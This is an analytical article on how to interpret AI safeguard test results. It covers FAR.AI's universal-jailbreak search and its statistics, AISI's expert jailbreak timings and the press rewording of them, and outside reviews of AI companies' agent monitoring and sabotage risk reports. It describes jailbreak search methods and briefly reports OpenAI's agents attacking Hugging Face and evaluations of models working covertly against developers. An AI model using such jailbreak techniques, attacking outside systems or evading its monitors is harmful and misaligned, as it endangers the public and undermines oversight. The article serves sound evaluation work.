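AISI's zero for GPT-5.5 is hard to interpret without the number of runs. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a Berkeley research nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, published zeros with their denominators. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes its search for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that get a model to answer harmful requests across a whole category. FAR.AI found 448 on Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), 249 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

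### How FAR.AI counted

Each trial is one attack, a fixed combination of building blocks that can be used with any harmful request. FAR.AI collected 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can form more than 100 million attacks. Software assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer composed another 500. FAR.AI tried all 1,500 on each model in five risk domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

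Each attack was first tested on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least four, it was tested on 24 more, and if it worked on at least half of those, it was tested on the domain's full set of 72. An attack was universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain. An attack that worked in several domains counted only once. The first screen lost few good attacks, since an attack that works on 75% of requests passes that screen 97% of the time.

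| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | 448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | 249 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals are poor overall success rates because they depend on the mix of attacks. Grok's 448 successful attacks are 30% of the 1,500 tried, but the rate would have been about 53% for the same model if 500 of the attacks had been random and 1,000 expert. The 448 successes also shouldn't be counted as separate weaknesses, because many may be minor variants of each other, as Timm and colleagues point out.

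### The rule of three

Suppose a share *p* of all the attacks that the software could assemble are universal against a given model. The probability that *n* independent draws include none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result has a probability of only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 = -2.996 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

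The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For 1,000 attacks, the bound is 0.3%.

This shortcut, the rule of three, comes from medicine, where a trial may record no case of a suspected side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it to 1975 in the medical literature, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalised it in 1983. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. For a sample of ten, it gives an upper limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

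The rule of three puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side. The exact intervals in earlier sections allow 2.5% on each side, which changes the 3 to 3.7 and raises the bound for 1,000 attacks from 0.3% to 0.37%. Either is acceptable if the writer states which one they used.

FAR.AI's random attacks meet the rule's assumptions unusually well. Many share building blocks, but the rule still works because the software drew the attacks independently from a defined pool, and the bound applies to that pool. The bound allows for many working attacks, however, since 0.3% of a pool of 100 million is 300,000 universal jailbreaks. It is also looser for any one kind of attack, because the software spread its draws evenly over 23 core building blocks. Each block had about 43 attacks, and no successes in 43 gives an upper bound of 7%.

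The zero results do rule out a weakness like Gemini's. If 1.8% of random attacks were universal against Claude Fable 5, only about one in 77 million searches of 1,000 attacks would find none.

### Why the expert attacks do not extend the sample

Adding the 500 expert attacks to the 1,000 random ones would lower the bound to 0.2%, but that bound would apply only to a mix of two random attacks for every expert one, which no real attacker has reason to use. The mix matters because the expert attacks succeeded 12 times as often as the random ones on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini.

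Taken alone, zero successes in 500 attacks gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the success rate of attacks this red-teamer would write, if the 500 are independent. They probably aren't, because one person wrote them all and favoured the same few building blocks. They are still strong evidence against a weakness like Gemini's. If each expert attack had a 46% chance of being universal, the chance that ten independent attacks would all fail is only 0.2%.

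Neither group covers techniques outside the 67 building blocks. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which they consider particularly effective against the most robust models but too expensive to run on this scale. More random attacks would tighten the bound for the same pool but add no new techniques to it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues more generally that if harm occurs only on inputs that the test almost never samples but real users often send, the test can find no harm even when the harm rate in use is close to 100%.

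### Successes that the judge may have missed

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask, when a study reports no adverse effects, how thoroughly it looked for them as well as how many patients took part. To detect successes, FAR.AI used an automated judge that counted a response as a success only if all three of its AI evaluators agreed. FAR.AI's researchers checked 600 responses by hand and found that the judge had missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures as successes.

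These errors make the 75% threshold much stricter than it looks. Under Chouldechova and colleagues' formula for a judge's errors, an attack has to work on about 98% of requests before its expected score reaches 75%.

In biology, the judge missed 33% of real successes and counted no failures as successes. A perfect attack would score 67% on average, and if the misses were independent, it would reach 54 of 72 only about 8% of the time. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in biology on Grok 4.5 with either set of attacks, and the judge's misses could partly explain this. But the same judge accepted ten expert attacks in biology on the older Grok 4.3, so its miss rate cannot be that high for every attack. It may miss fewer successes among the complete, detailed answers that the strongest attacks produce.

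Nobody has measured the judge's miss rate for the two models with no finds. FAR.AI's staff read 100 responses from each of two predecessors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and in the end classed none as a real success, so the sample can't show how often the judge misses one. By the rule of three, fewer than 3% of responses from each older model were real successes. That makes widespread undetected failure unlikely, but a rare attack could still work on nearly every request.

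### What "above $14,200" means

FAR.AI also expressed its results in money. It divided what it had spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which gave $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With no finds, that division is impossible, but the rule of three has a version for costs. If finds arrive at a constant rate per dollar, with an average cost of *M* dollars each, the probability of finding nothing after spending *T* dollars is

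$$e^{-T/M} = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; M = \frac{T}{2.996} \approx \frac{T}{3}.$$

A search that spends *T* and finds nothing therefore gives a 95% lower bound of *T*/3 on the average cost of a find.

For the two models in which the search found no universal jailbreak, FAR.AI gives a cost above $14,200. The appendix by Timm and colleagues shows that this figure has already been divided by three, so dividing it again to get $4,700 would be a mistake. The full search cost is about $42,500, which comes from their cost model and is not a record of money spent.

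Timm and colleagues overstate the result when they write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. The bound applies to the average cost, and a lucky attacker would spend less. If the average were exactly $14,200, 63% of attackers would succeed for less than that, and one in ten for under $1,500.

FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 bound for all twelve combinations of model and domain in which random search found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5, even though the formula includes each model's own price per request. It also gives the same bound for two different attackers. One tries each candidate attack on eight requests and drops it if it does badly, while the other tests every candidate on 103 requests. If nearly all candidates fail early, the first attacker makes about a thirteenth as many requests, so by the published formula the bound should fall to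 roughly $1,100. Timm and colleagues do not explain why it stays at $14,200, which seems to fit only the second attacker.

### The hundredfold gap

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes a cost gap of more than a hundredfold between models. Dividing $14,200 by $58 gives 245, but $14,200 comes from the cost model, while $58 is simply spending divided by the number of finds. The cost model's estimates for Grok and Gemini are higher than simple division gives, because the model discounts near-duplicates and includes the expense of confirming that an attack is reliable. The last three rows of the table compare figures calculated the same way. Each entry is a minimum, since the true cost for the two models with no universal jailbreak found could be much higher.

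| Basis of comparison | Gap to Grok 4.5 | Gap to Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| $14,200 against average spending per find | 245 times | 51 times |
| Modelled cost for an attacker who screens, by domain | 69 to 139 times | 24 to 46 times |
| Modelled cost for an attacker who never screens, by domain | 15 to 20 times | 2 to 7 times |
| Share of random attacks that are universal (bound of 0.3%) | 21 times | 6 times |

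The last row doesn't depend on a cost model. With equal numbers of attacks, the smallest gap consistent with the zeros is the number of finds on the weaker model divided by three, which is 21 for Grok (63/3) and 6 for Gemini (18/3). The models rank in the same order on every basis, and Timm and colleagues found that the order also stayed the same when they changed the settings of their cost model. The size of the gap is much less certain. On like-for-like costs, it is "more than a hundredfold" in only two of Grok's domains, and only if $14,200 is the right bound for an attacker who screens.

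On average, an attack on Grok that is universal in at least one domain costs $58. The announcement also wrongly claims that this was enough for an attack that worked "across every domain we tested", although FAR.AI found none that was universal in biology. The announcement gives $24 as the cost of attacking Grok in the cyber domain alone, while the cost model puts it at $206, so a dollar figure means little without the method used to calculate it. Timm and colleagues warn that all their costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and recommend using the figures to compare models, not as prices.

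### When a clean result is informative

A clean result is good evidence against a high failure rate and poor evidence against a low one. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, like the one used earlier for a passed audit. If the choice is between a harm rate *p*₁ and a lower rate *p*₀, then *n* independent trials without harm multiply the odds of the higher rate by

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n}.$$

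Kaur's example uses 520 prompts, the same number as in AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. It sets *p*₀ at half of *p*₁ because developers often claim to have halved a harm rate.

| | 1% against 0.5% | 0.1% against 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean result at the higher rate | 0.5% | 59% |
| Effect of a clean result on the odds of the higher rate | Divides them by 13.7 | Divides them by 1.3 |
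| Effect of exactly one harmful answer | Divides them by 6.8 | Multiplies them by 1.5 |
| Clean prompts needed to divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 |

A clean result on 520 prompts is substantial evidence that the harm rate is below 1%. If the rate were 0.1%, most tests of that size would also come back clean. For either rate, the one-sided upper bound after a clean result is 0.57%, or one in 174, because the bound depends only on the count of harmful responses in the 520 prompts.

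Kaur concludes that at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result outweighs a single observed failure, but at that rate both results are evidence for a lower one. In 520 prompts, a model with a 1% rate should produce about five harmful answers and a model with a 0.5% rate about three, so a single harmful answer is more likely at the lower rate. A single failure is evidence for the higher rate only when harm is rarer, below about 0.27% with 520 prompts. Kaur also notes that a reproduced failure shows that the model can produce the harmful answer, which no number of clean trials can rule out.

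The evidence at 0.1% is weak partly because a rate and half that rate are hard to tell apart. But even compared with a model that never fails, 520 clean prompts divide the odds of a 0.1% rate by only 1.7. For rarer harms, enough testing may be impractical. If testers can run 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot even halve the odds of a rate below about 0.0014% against half that rate.

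Applied to FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks, the formula gives very different answers depending on which rates are compared. A clean result divides the odds of Gemini's 1.8% rate against a 0.1% rate by about 28 million, but it divides the odds of 0.1% against 0.05% by only 1.6. The search is therefore excellent evidence that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are harder to break than Gemini in this way, but almost no evidence about how rare their remaining weaknesses are.

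The same formula applies to skilled attackers if *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the chances that a whole campaign succeeds against an unsafe and a safe model. An expert's campaign of 100 prompts, each chosen in light of the last answer, then counts as one trial. In an invented example, Kaur sets the chances at 90% and 10%, so one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A fixed set of prompts with a harm rate of 0.1% would need about 4,400 prompts to lower the odds as much. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of safe models, one failure divides the odds by only 1.5. Estimating *p*₁ requires a positive control, and estimating *p*₀ requires a model known to be acceptable, which is harder to establish.

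Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company, and the paper is a preprint. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, and readers can check the calculations by hand. The paper assumes its harm rates, so it shows how many prompts it would take to support a given claim, not how often current models fail.

### How clean results fared with other testers

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.5 with either set of attacks. But AISI's expert red-teamers had earlier found one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI may have fixed that weakness before FAR.AI's test, so the two results need not conflict.

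OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol used more than 700,000 GPU hours. Yet AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the release, some within hours, according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the attacks that AISI reported. The cost version of the rule of three works for hours as well as dollars, but only within a single search method, and an hour of computing is not equivalent to an hour of an expert's time.

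Five days after FAR.AI published its leaderboard, its chief executive co-wrote *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), which reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The article does not date the discovery, so the jailbreak may be one of those that AISI found before the release. Either way, the zero on the leaderboard describes FAR.AI's pool of attacks and should not be quoted as "no universal jailbreak exists".

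Claude Fable 5 has held up better. Anthropic says that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff spent a combined thousands of hours attacking its safeguards before launch, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak that worked across a wide range of cyber capabilities. If the total was 3,000 hours, the rule of three would put the average time to find one above 1,000 hours. That figure assumes that every hour had the same chance of success, which is unlikely with such different teams. Anthropic expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. That fits *State of Jailbreaks*, in which Davies, whose team has tested safeguards with most of the leading developers, reports a 100% success rate across frontier models, although the attacks now take far more work.

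Narrower jailbreaks can matter even when no universal one is known. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Fable 5 within days of launch. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 redeployed* (2026) says the company suspended the model on 12 June, when export controls took effect, and restored it on 1 July. FAR.AI tested it about two weeks later.

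The count also depends on what testers accept as a jailbreak. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports tests by 0DIN, which runs a bug-bounty programme for AI models. 0DIN found that 11 previously known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on Opus 4.8. Both results can be correct, because an attack can work on some requests but on far fewer than 75% of those in a domain.

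## A fortyfold difference between two models reported as a general improvement

Safeguards that eventually fail can still differ in how much work it takes to break them, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) measures in expert time. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI's first public analysis of two years of testing, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert red-teamer needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on Model A and more than seven hours on Model B. Seven hours is 42 times ten minutes, which AISI rounds to 40. On the day of publication, the government and the trade press described this one comparison as progress between generations of models.

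### How the wording changed

The AI Security Institute (AISI) stated the result narrowly. The heading above its chart refers to "certain" model safeguards, and the report adds that progress can seem "rapid or very muted" depending on which systems and types of misuse are measured. Its shorter public summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, also names the two models and the biological requests, then says the progress "is not universal."

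The UK government's press release of 18 December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the search time rose "from minutes to several hours between model generations". It mentions that every system remains vulnerable and that protection varies across companies, but not that the figure comes from one pair of models and applies only to biological misuse. "Generations" also suggests successive models from one developer, although AISI has not said who made either model.

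CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* repeated the press release's wording. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* left out the number 40 and changed the wording to "multiple" generations. A few days later, AISI itself listed improving safeguards among its report's trends in a post about its achievements that year.

| Telling | What it compares | Wording of the result |
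|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, full report | Two models, biological misuse | "a 40x difference in expert effort" |
| AI Security Institute, public summary | Two models, biological misuse | "a 40x increase in time" |
| UK government, press release | "model generations" | "a roughly 40-fold improvement" |
| Computer Weekly | "multiple model generations" | "a significant improvement" |
| AI Security Institute, review of the year | Nothing specific | "improving safeguards" |

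### What the two times measure

Davies, whose team at AISI attacks the safeguards, had presented the same comparison in his talk on 1 December. He called search time a "pretty rough metric" and said there had been "real progress", with some caveats. One was that the team broke Model A in 10 minutes using a public attack it already knew, but needed a new attack for Model B.

The 10 minutes therefore exclude the time it took to discover that attack. If the attack had not worked on Model A, the team might have needed hours to invent another. But a real attacker could also save time by using a public attack, so the 10 minutes are still some evidence of how exposed Model A was.

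Two other details suggest that the fortyfold figure is too low. AISI gives the time for Model B as "7+" hours, so it is a minimum. The jailbreak AISI found for Model B also worked on 89% of requests, compared with 98% for Model A, and reaching 98% would presumably have taken longer.

AISI and Davies give three more pairs of search times, which they use to show how uneven safeguards are.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
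|---|---|---|---|
| Models A and B, six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | 7+ hours | 42 |
| Two recent models from different developers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| One model, other harmful requests against biological ones | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| An open-weight model against a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |

An open-weight model is one whose internal parameters anyone can download, which lets attackers strip out its safeguards.

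The third row matters most for the press release. One model's safeguards against biological requests held for five hours, but the team got past its safeguards against other harmful requests in 10 minutes, as quickly as it had broken Model A. The "40-fold improvement" therefore doesn't apply to that model's safety rules in general. The second row matters because, if different developers made Models A and B, some of the fortyfold difference may be due to the companies rather than the six months. FAR.AI's later cost comparison also found large gaps between models that were available at the same time.

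### An interval from one search per model

With one search time per model, computing a confidence interval for the ratio of the average times requires an assumption about how search times vary. The simplest assumption is an exponential distribution, which means the expert has the same chance of success in every minute, however long the search has already lasted.

Let μ_A and μ_B be the average search times that many experts would need on the two models. Divide each observed time by its own average to get *U* for Model A and *V* for Model B. Both are then exponential with an average of 1. For a given value *u* of *U*, the probability that *V* is at most *ru* is 1 − e^(−*ru*). Averaging over all values of *u* gives

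$$P\!\left(\frac{V}{U}\le r\right)=\int_0^\infty e^{-u}\left(1-e^{-ru}\right)du = 1-\frac{1}{1+r}=\frac{r}{1+r}.$$

This probability is 2.5% at *r* = 1/39 and 97.5% at *r* = 39. Since *V*/*U* is the observed ratio divided by the true ratio μ_B/μ_A, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\text{observed ratio}}{39}\;\le\;\frac{\mu_B}{\mu_A}\;\le\;39\times\text{observed ratio}.$$

For an observed ratio of 40, the interval runs from about 1 to 1,560. It barely excludes equal robustness between the two models (the two-sided p-value is 2/41, or 0.049), and it includes improvements of more than a thousandfold.

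Even if the true ratio were exactly 40, a single pair of searches would produce an observed ratio between 20 and 80 only one time in three. More searches would narrow the interval quickly at first. If five experts had searched each model and the ratio of their average times had been 40, the interval would be 11 to 149. With ten experts per model, it would be 16 to 99. Each search needs someone who does not yet know the answer, a requirement that also limited the auditing games with human teams.

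### Why the exponential assumption is rough

In a real search, the chance of success changes over time. The expert first tries known attacks, which takes minutes, and starts inventing new ones if those fail, which can take hours or days. The expert also learns about the model's defences, so the tenth hour may be more productive than the first.

These departures can make the interval narrower or wider. If every search has to pass through four stages, each with an exponential duration and the same average, total times vary less, and the interval for a ratio of 40 shrinks to between 9 and 177. If times vary more than the exponential allows, because some searches end with a known attack and others require a new one, the interval grows. With a gamma distribution whose standard deviation is 1.4 times its average, it would run from 0.06 to about 26,000, so Model B could be the easier one to break.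 We can't tell from two times which of these distributions is right.

The two searches may also differ for reasons other than chance. AISI does not report whether the same person attacked both models. If so, that person would have had six more months of practice by the time of Model B, which would shorten the search and make the model look weaker than it was.

### Choosing the pair afterwards

The interval assumes that AISI picked the two models before it knew their search times. AISI offers the pair as an example and does not explain how it chose it. By the formula above, two equally robust models would produce a ratio of 40 or more in a given direction 1 time in 41. If an institute compared six independent pairs of equally robust models and published the largest ratio, that ratio would be 40 or more about 14% of the time:

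$$1-\left(\frac{40}{41}\right)^6 = 0.138.$$

A large ratio is even easier to find when one can choose which models to compare. If ten models are equally robust and each has one search time drawn from the same exponential distribution, the longest time is at least 40 times the shortest in about half of cases. In half of those cases, the newer model would have the longer time.

None of this is evidence that AISI searched for a striking pair of models. But of the four ratios that AISI and Davies gave, the government chose the largest for its press release, which was also the only one that described a change over time. The other three describe gaps that still existed between developers, types of request and forms of access. To show whether 40 is typical, AISI would need to publish the search times and release dates for all the models it has attacked.

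### A trend from two points

A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so two points cannot show whether a trend exists. If the fortyfold increase in six months were a trend, it would mean a doubling every 34 days. At that pace, the next model would hold out for 280 hours and the one after it for 11,200, more than five years of full-time work. But the interval of 1 to 1,560 around the fortyfold figure allows a doubling time anywhere from 17 days to nearly 14 years.

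The same report also estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete without human help doubles roughly every eight months. That estimate uses a series of models from early 2023 to mid-2025, so readers can see how far individual models lie from the curve. Readers cannot make that check for Models A and B. AISI did not extrapolate from them, and it warned that its report "should not be read as a forecast".

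People with statistical training also tend to read too much into small samples. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers* (1971), partly by questioning psychologists at professional meetings. One question described an experiment with 20 subjects that had confirmed a theory with a statistically significant result (z = 2.23). The psychologists estimated the probability that 10 more subjects, analyzed separately, would also give a significant result on a one-tailed test. Their median estimate was 85%. A reasonable estimate is about 48%, because the smaller group has much less power to detect the same effect.

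Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people expect even a small sample to resemble the population it comes from. Researchers with this belief place too much confidence in early trends. They also rarely attribute an unexpected result to chance, because they can usually think of a cause for it.

This belief may explain why "two models" became "model generations". Someone who expects any pair of models to resemble other pairs would see little reason to mention the number of pairs. The belief explains the change at Computer Weekly less well, since a journalist who worked from the press release could not have known that there was only one pair.

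### The case for AISI's reading

The calculation with exponential times uses only the lengths of the two searches and leaves out how the attacks worked. The attack on Model A was public and worked on 98% of requests, so anyone who knew of it could have repeated the result. The team broke Model B only after developing a new attack. The low end of the interval requires that Model A was broken quickly by luck. If its average search time had been seven hours, an expert would have had about a 2% chance of success within 10 minutes. Luck is a poor explanation for the difference between the attacks, and it is reasonable to conclude that Model B's safeguards against biological misuse were better than Model A's.

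Developers had also made changes that would be expected to have this effect. The web version of the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), credits several of them: OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, a method of safety training; Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, separate systems that monitor conversations as they happen; and greater effort by companies to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly. AISI does not say which of these changes applied to Model B, so they make an improvement plausible but don't show how much of the fortyfold difference each one caused.

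Davies judged the improvement real. He said that six months earlier he would have been very happy to hear that a model would take his team seven hours. His judgement draws on many more searches than the two in the chart, but the public cannot check that evidence. He also works with the companies to repair the weaknesses his team finds. He does not think the problem is close to solved, because attackers have responded to each advance with more sophisticated methods.

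AISI's explanation for the gain is hard to reconcile with the government's wording. If safeguards improve because a company invests in them, a new generation of models will not be safer merely because it is new. AISI examined this using results from a public attack competition it ran with Gray Swan. It compared each model's resistance to a set of successful attacks with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The two were only weakly related, with differences in capability accounting for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Some more capable models may even be easier to attack, for example if they understand a language or code that a weaker monitoring system cannot read.

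### Search times for models tested in 2026

A third and fourth search time for biological misuse would show whether the increase continued, but AISI does not appear to have published a comparable series in 2026. The closest evidence is the universal cyber jailbreaks that AISI found on GPT-5.6 before its release in July 2026. According to OpenAI, AISI often developed them "within hours". Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, with no apparent loss of ability.

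These hours are not directly comparable with the 10 minutes and the seven hours. AISI's testers could read the reasoning of the system that monitored the model, had the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An ordinary attacker has none of this and would probably need longer. Cyber requests are also harder to separate from legitimate work than most requests about biological weapons, which may make them harder to block.

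The result is still evidence against reading the fortyfold increase as a general rate. If every type of safeguard had become 40 times harder to break every six months, a jailbreak in the summer of 2026 would have taken at least 280 hours of expert time. The testers' extra access could explain some of the gap between that figure and "within hours", but to explain all of it, the access would have to save them more than nine-tenths of their work.

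Testing of Claude Fable 5 points in the other direction. Anthropic reports that thousands of hours of testing before launch produced no broad universal cyber jailbreak, so the effort needed may have kept rising for at least one developer. The two results fit AISI's description of uneven progress better than they fit a single trend, although the testers differed, as did their access and definitions of success.

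The time experts need to find a jailbreak also depends on their tools. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A red-teamer who uses it may need fewer hours than before to jailbreak an unchanged model. A useful series of measurements would therefore have to test old and new models with the same tools.

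### Jailbreaks in every system tested

Alongside the fortyfold difference, AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The strength of that result depends on how many systems it covers. AISI says it has studied more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023, but that work includes tests of scientific knowledge, cyber skills and other abilities, and AISI does not say how many of the systems had their safeguards attacked. Davies names three examples: ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

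| Systems attacked, all with a jailbreak found | Exact 95% lower bound on the true share | Chance that the next similar system also falls, with a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 80% |
| 10 | 69% | 92% |
| 30 | 88% | 97% |

The last column is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the mean of the Beta posterior after *n* successes in *n* trials. If AISI attacked all 30 systems, the result is strong evidence that nearly every comparable system of that period had a universal jailbreak that AISI's experts could find. If it attacked only a few, a general claim needs most of its support from other evidence. One team made all the attacks and could reuse its methods from one system to the next, so even 30 results would provide less evidence than 30 independent ones.

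The choice of systems probably does not exaggerate the result. AISI worked with the leading companies, which have the most money to spend on safeguards, so other developers' systems are unlikely to be much harder to break. It also found that open-weight models are particularly difficult to protect.

A more serious problem is that the outcome depends on when the testers stop. A team that keeps going until it succeeds will report a jailbreak in every system, whether the search takes 10 minutes or 10 weeks. AISI does not give a time limit for its searches. Its claim could therefore be true even if safeguards now take far more effort to defeat. Readers would need search times like those for Models A and B to tell whether they do.

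The UK government also reworded this finding in its press release. AISI wrote that it had found jailbreaks in every system, and the government wrote that every system "remains vulnerable to some form of bypass". AISI reports weaknesses so that developers can fix them, and a particular jailbreak may no longer work by the time the public hears of it. "Remains vulnerable" therefore assumes that someone would find another. Davies expects this too, but it is a forecast about further searches, and AISI's count covers only the searches it had already made.

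"Every system" would also become false as soon as a single system resisted. Claude Fable 5 may have been the first exception, at least for broad cyber jailbreaks. One exception in 31 would still leave the estimated share at 97%, but it would matter a great deal to a company that wants to know whether such a safeguard can be built.

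## A few outside reviews inside AI companies

A jailbreak shows how a model behaves under attack. Reviewers need internal material to check how a company trains its models, monitors its AI agents or concludes that a risk is low, and only the company can give them access to it. Few such reviews exist. The table below lists eight from October 2025 to November 2026. METR took part in all eight, and it disputed part of Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6.

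Three of the eight are reviews of documents. In each, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that a particular risk was low, and METR checked the argument against material that the public cannot see. The first was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Two months later, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development.

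In the other five, reviewers examined models, software, data or an incident. METR (2026) describes in a progress report how one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic to test the software that monitors the company's AI agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers four companies. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports how long the investigation lasted. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* covers a pilot review of OpenAI's agent monitoring by the same two nonprofits. The most recent of the eight measured how fast Anthropic's models are improving, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic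 is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

| Review | People, time and access | Subject or finding |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, other material | Examined the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk |
| METR on the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Unredacted report, other material | Agreed with the risk level, found several supporting claims weak |
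| METR on Anthropic's agent monitoring, March 2026 | One person for three weeks, with access to internal systems | Found several new weaknesses |
| METR on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessed February to March 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning | Assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally |
| METR on Anthropic's case about automated research, May 2026 | Non-public material | Agreed with the risk level, found the report's evidence inadequate |
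| METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | Three people, six days on site | Investigated the agents' behaviour, with much of the analysis left to AI |
| METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's agent monitoring, October 2026 | Two people for three weeks, with internal code, documents and some technical staff | Found several new weaknesses |
| METR on Anthropic's rate of progress, November 2026 | Internal data supplied over about 11 weeks, staff interviews | Estimated that models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier |

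Any of the companies could have refused to be reviewed. Anthropic invited METR to study its rate of progress. METR itself organised the exercise with four companies, but each could have withdrawn partway. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it access and let it use their models for free. Since METR took part in all eight reviews, a mistake in its usual methods could affect them all.

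METR could check some of the changes that followed its criticism. In the March and May 2026 reviews, it examined both Anthropic's original report and a revised version. After the monitoring pilot, OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their summary in October.

### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

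On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for further reviews. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) describe the tasks and terms.

| Evaluator | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI selects the staff they may interview |
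| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI missed, and test whether OpenAI's own systems can recognise it | METR decides what to investigate in the first part; the scope of the second was still under discussion |
| Transluce | Assess whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are sufficient | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |

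Critics compared these terms with a September promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators employee-like access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the promise. Mother Jones objects that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the evaluators examine.

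A month earlier, Anthropic had given six METR employees broader access, with company hardware, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

All of these evaluators are independent in that they do not work for the developer. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists Anthropic's other conditions: the expertise to notice when a test has failed, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. An evaluator can have the expertise and this independence but still lack sufficient access and the freedom to publish.

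### What "75% to 94%" describes

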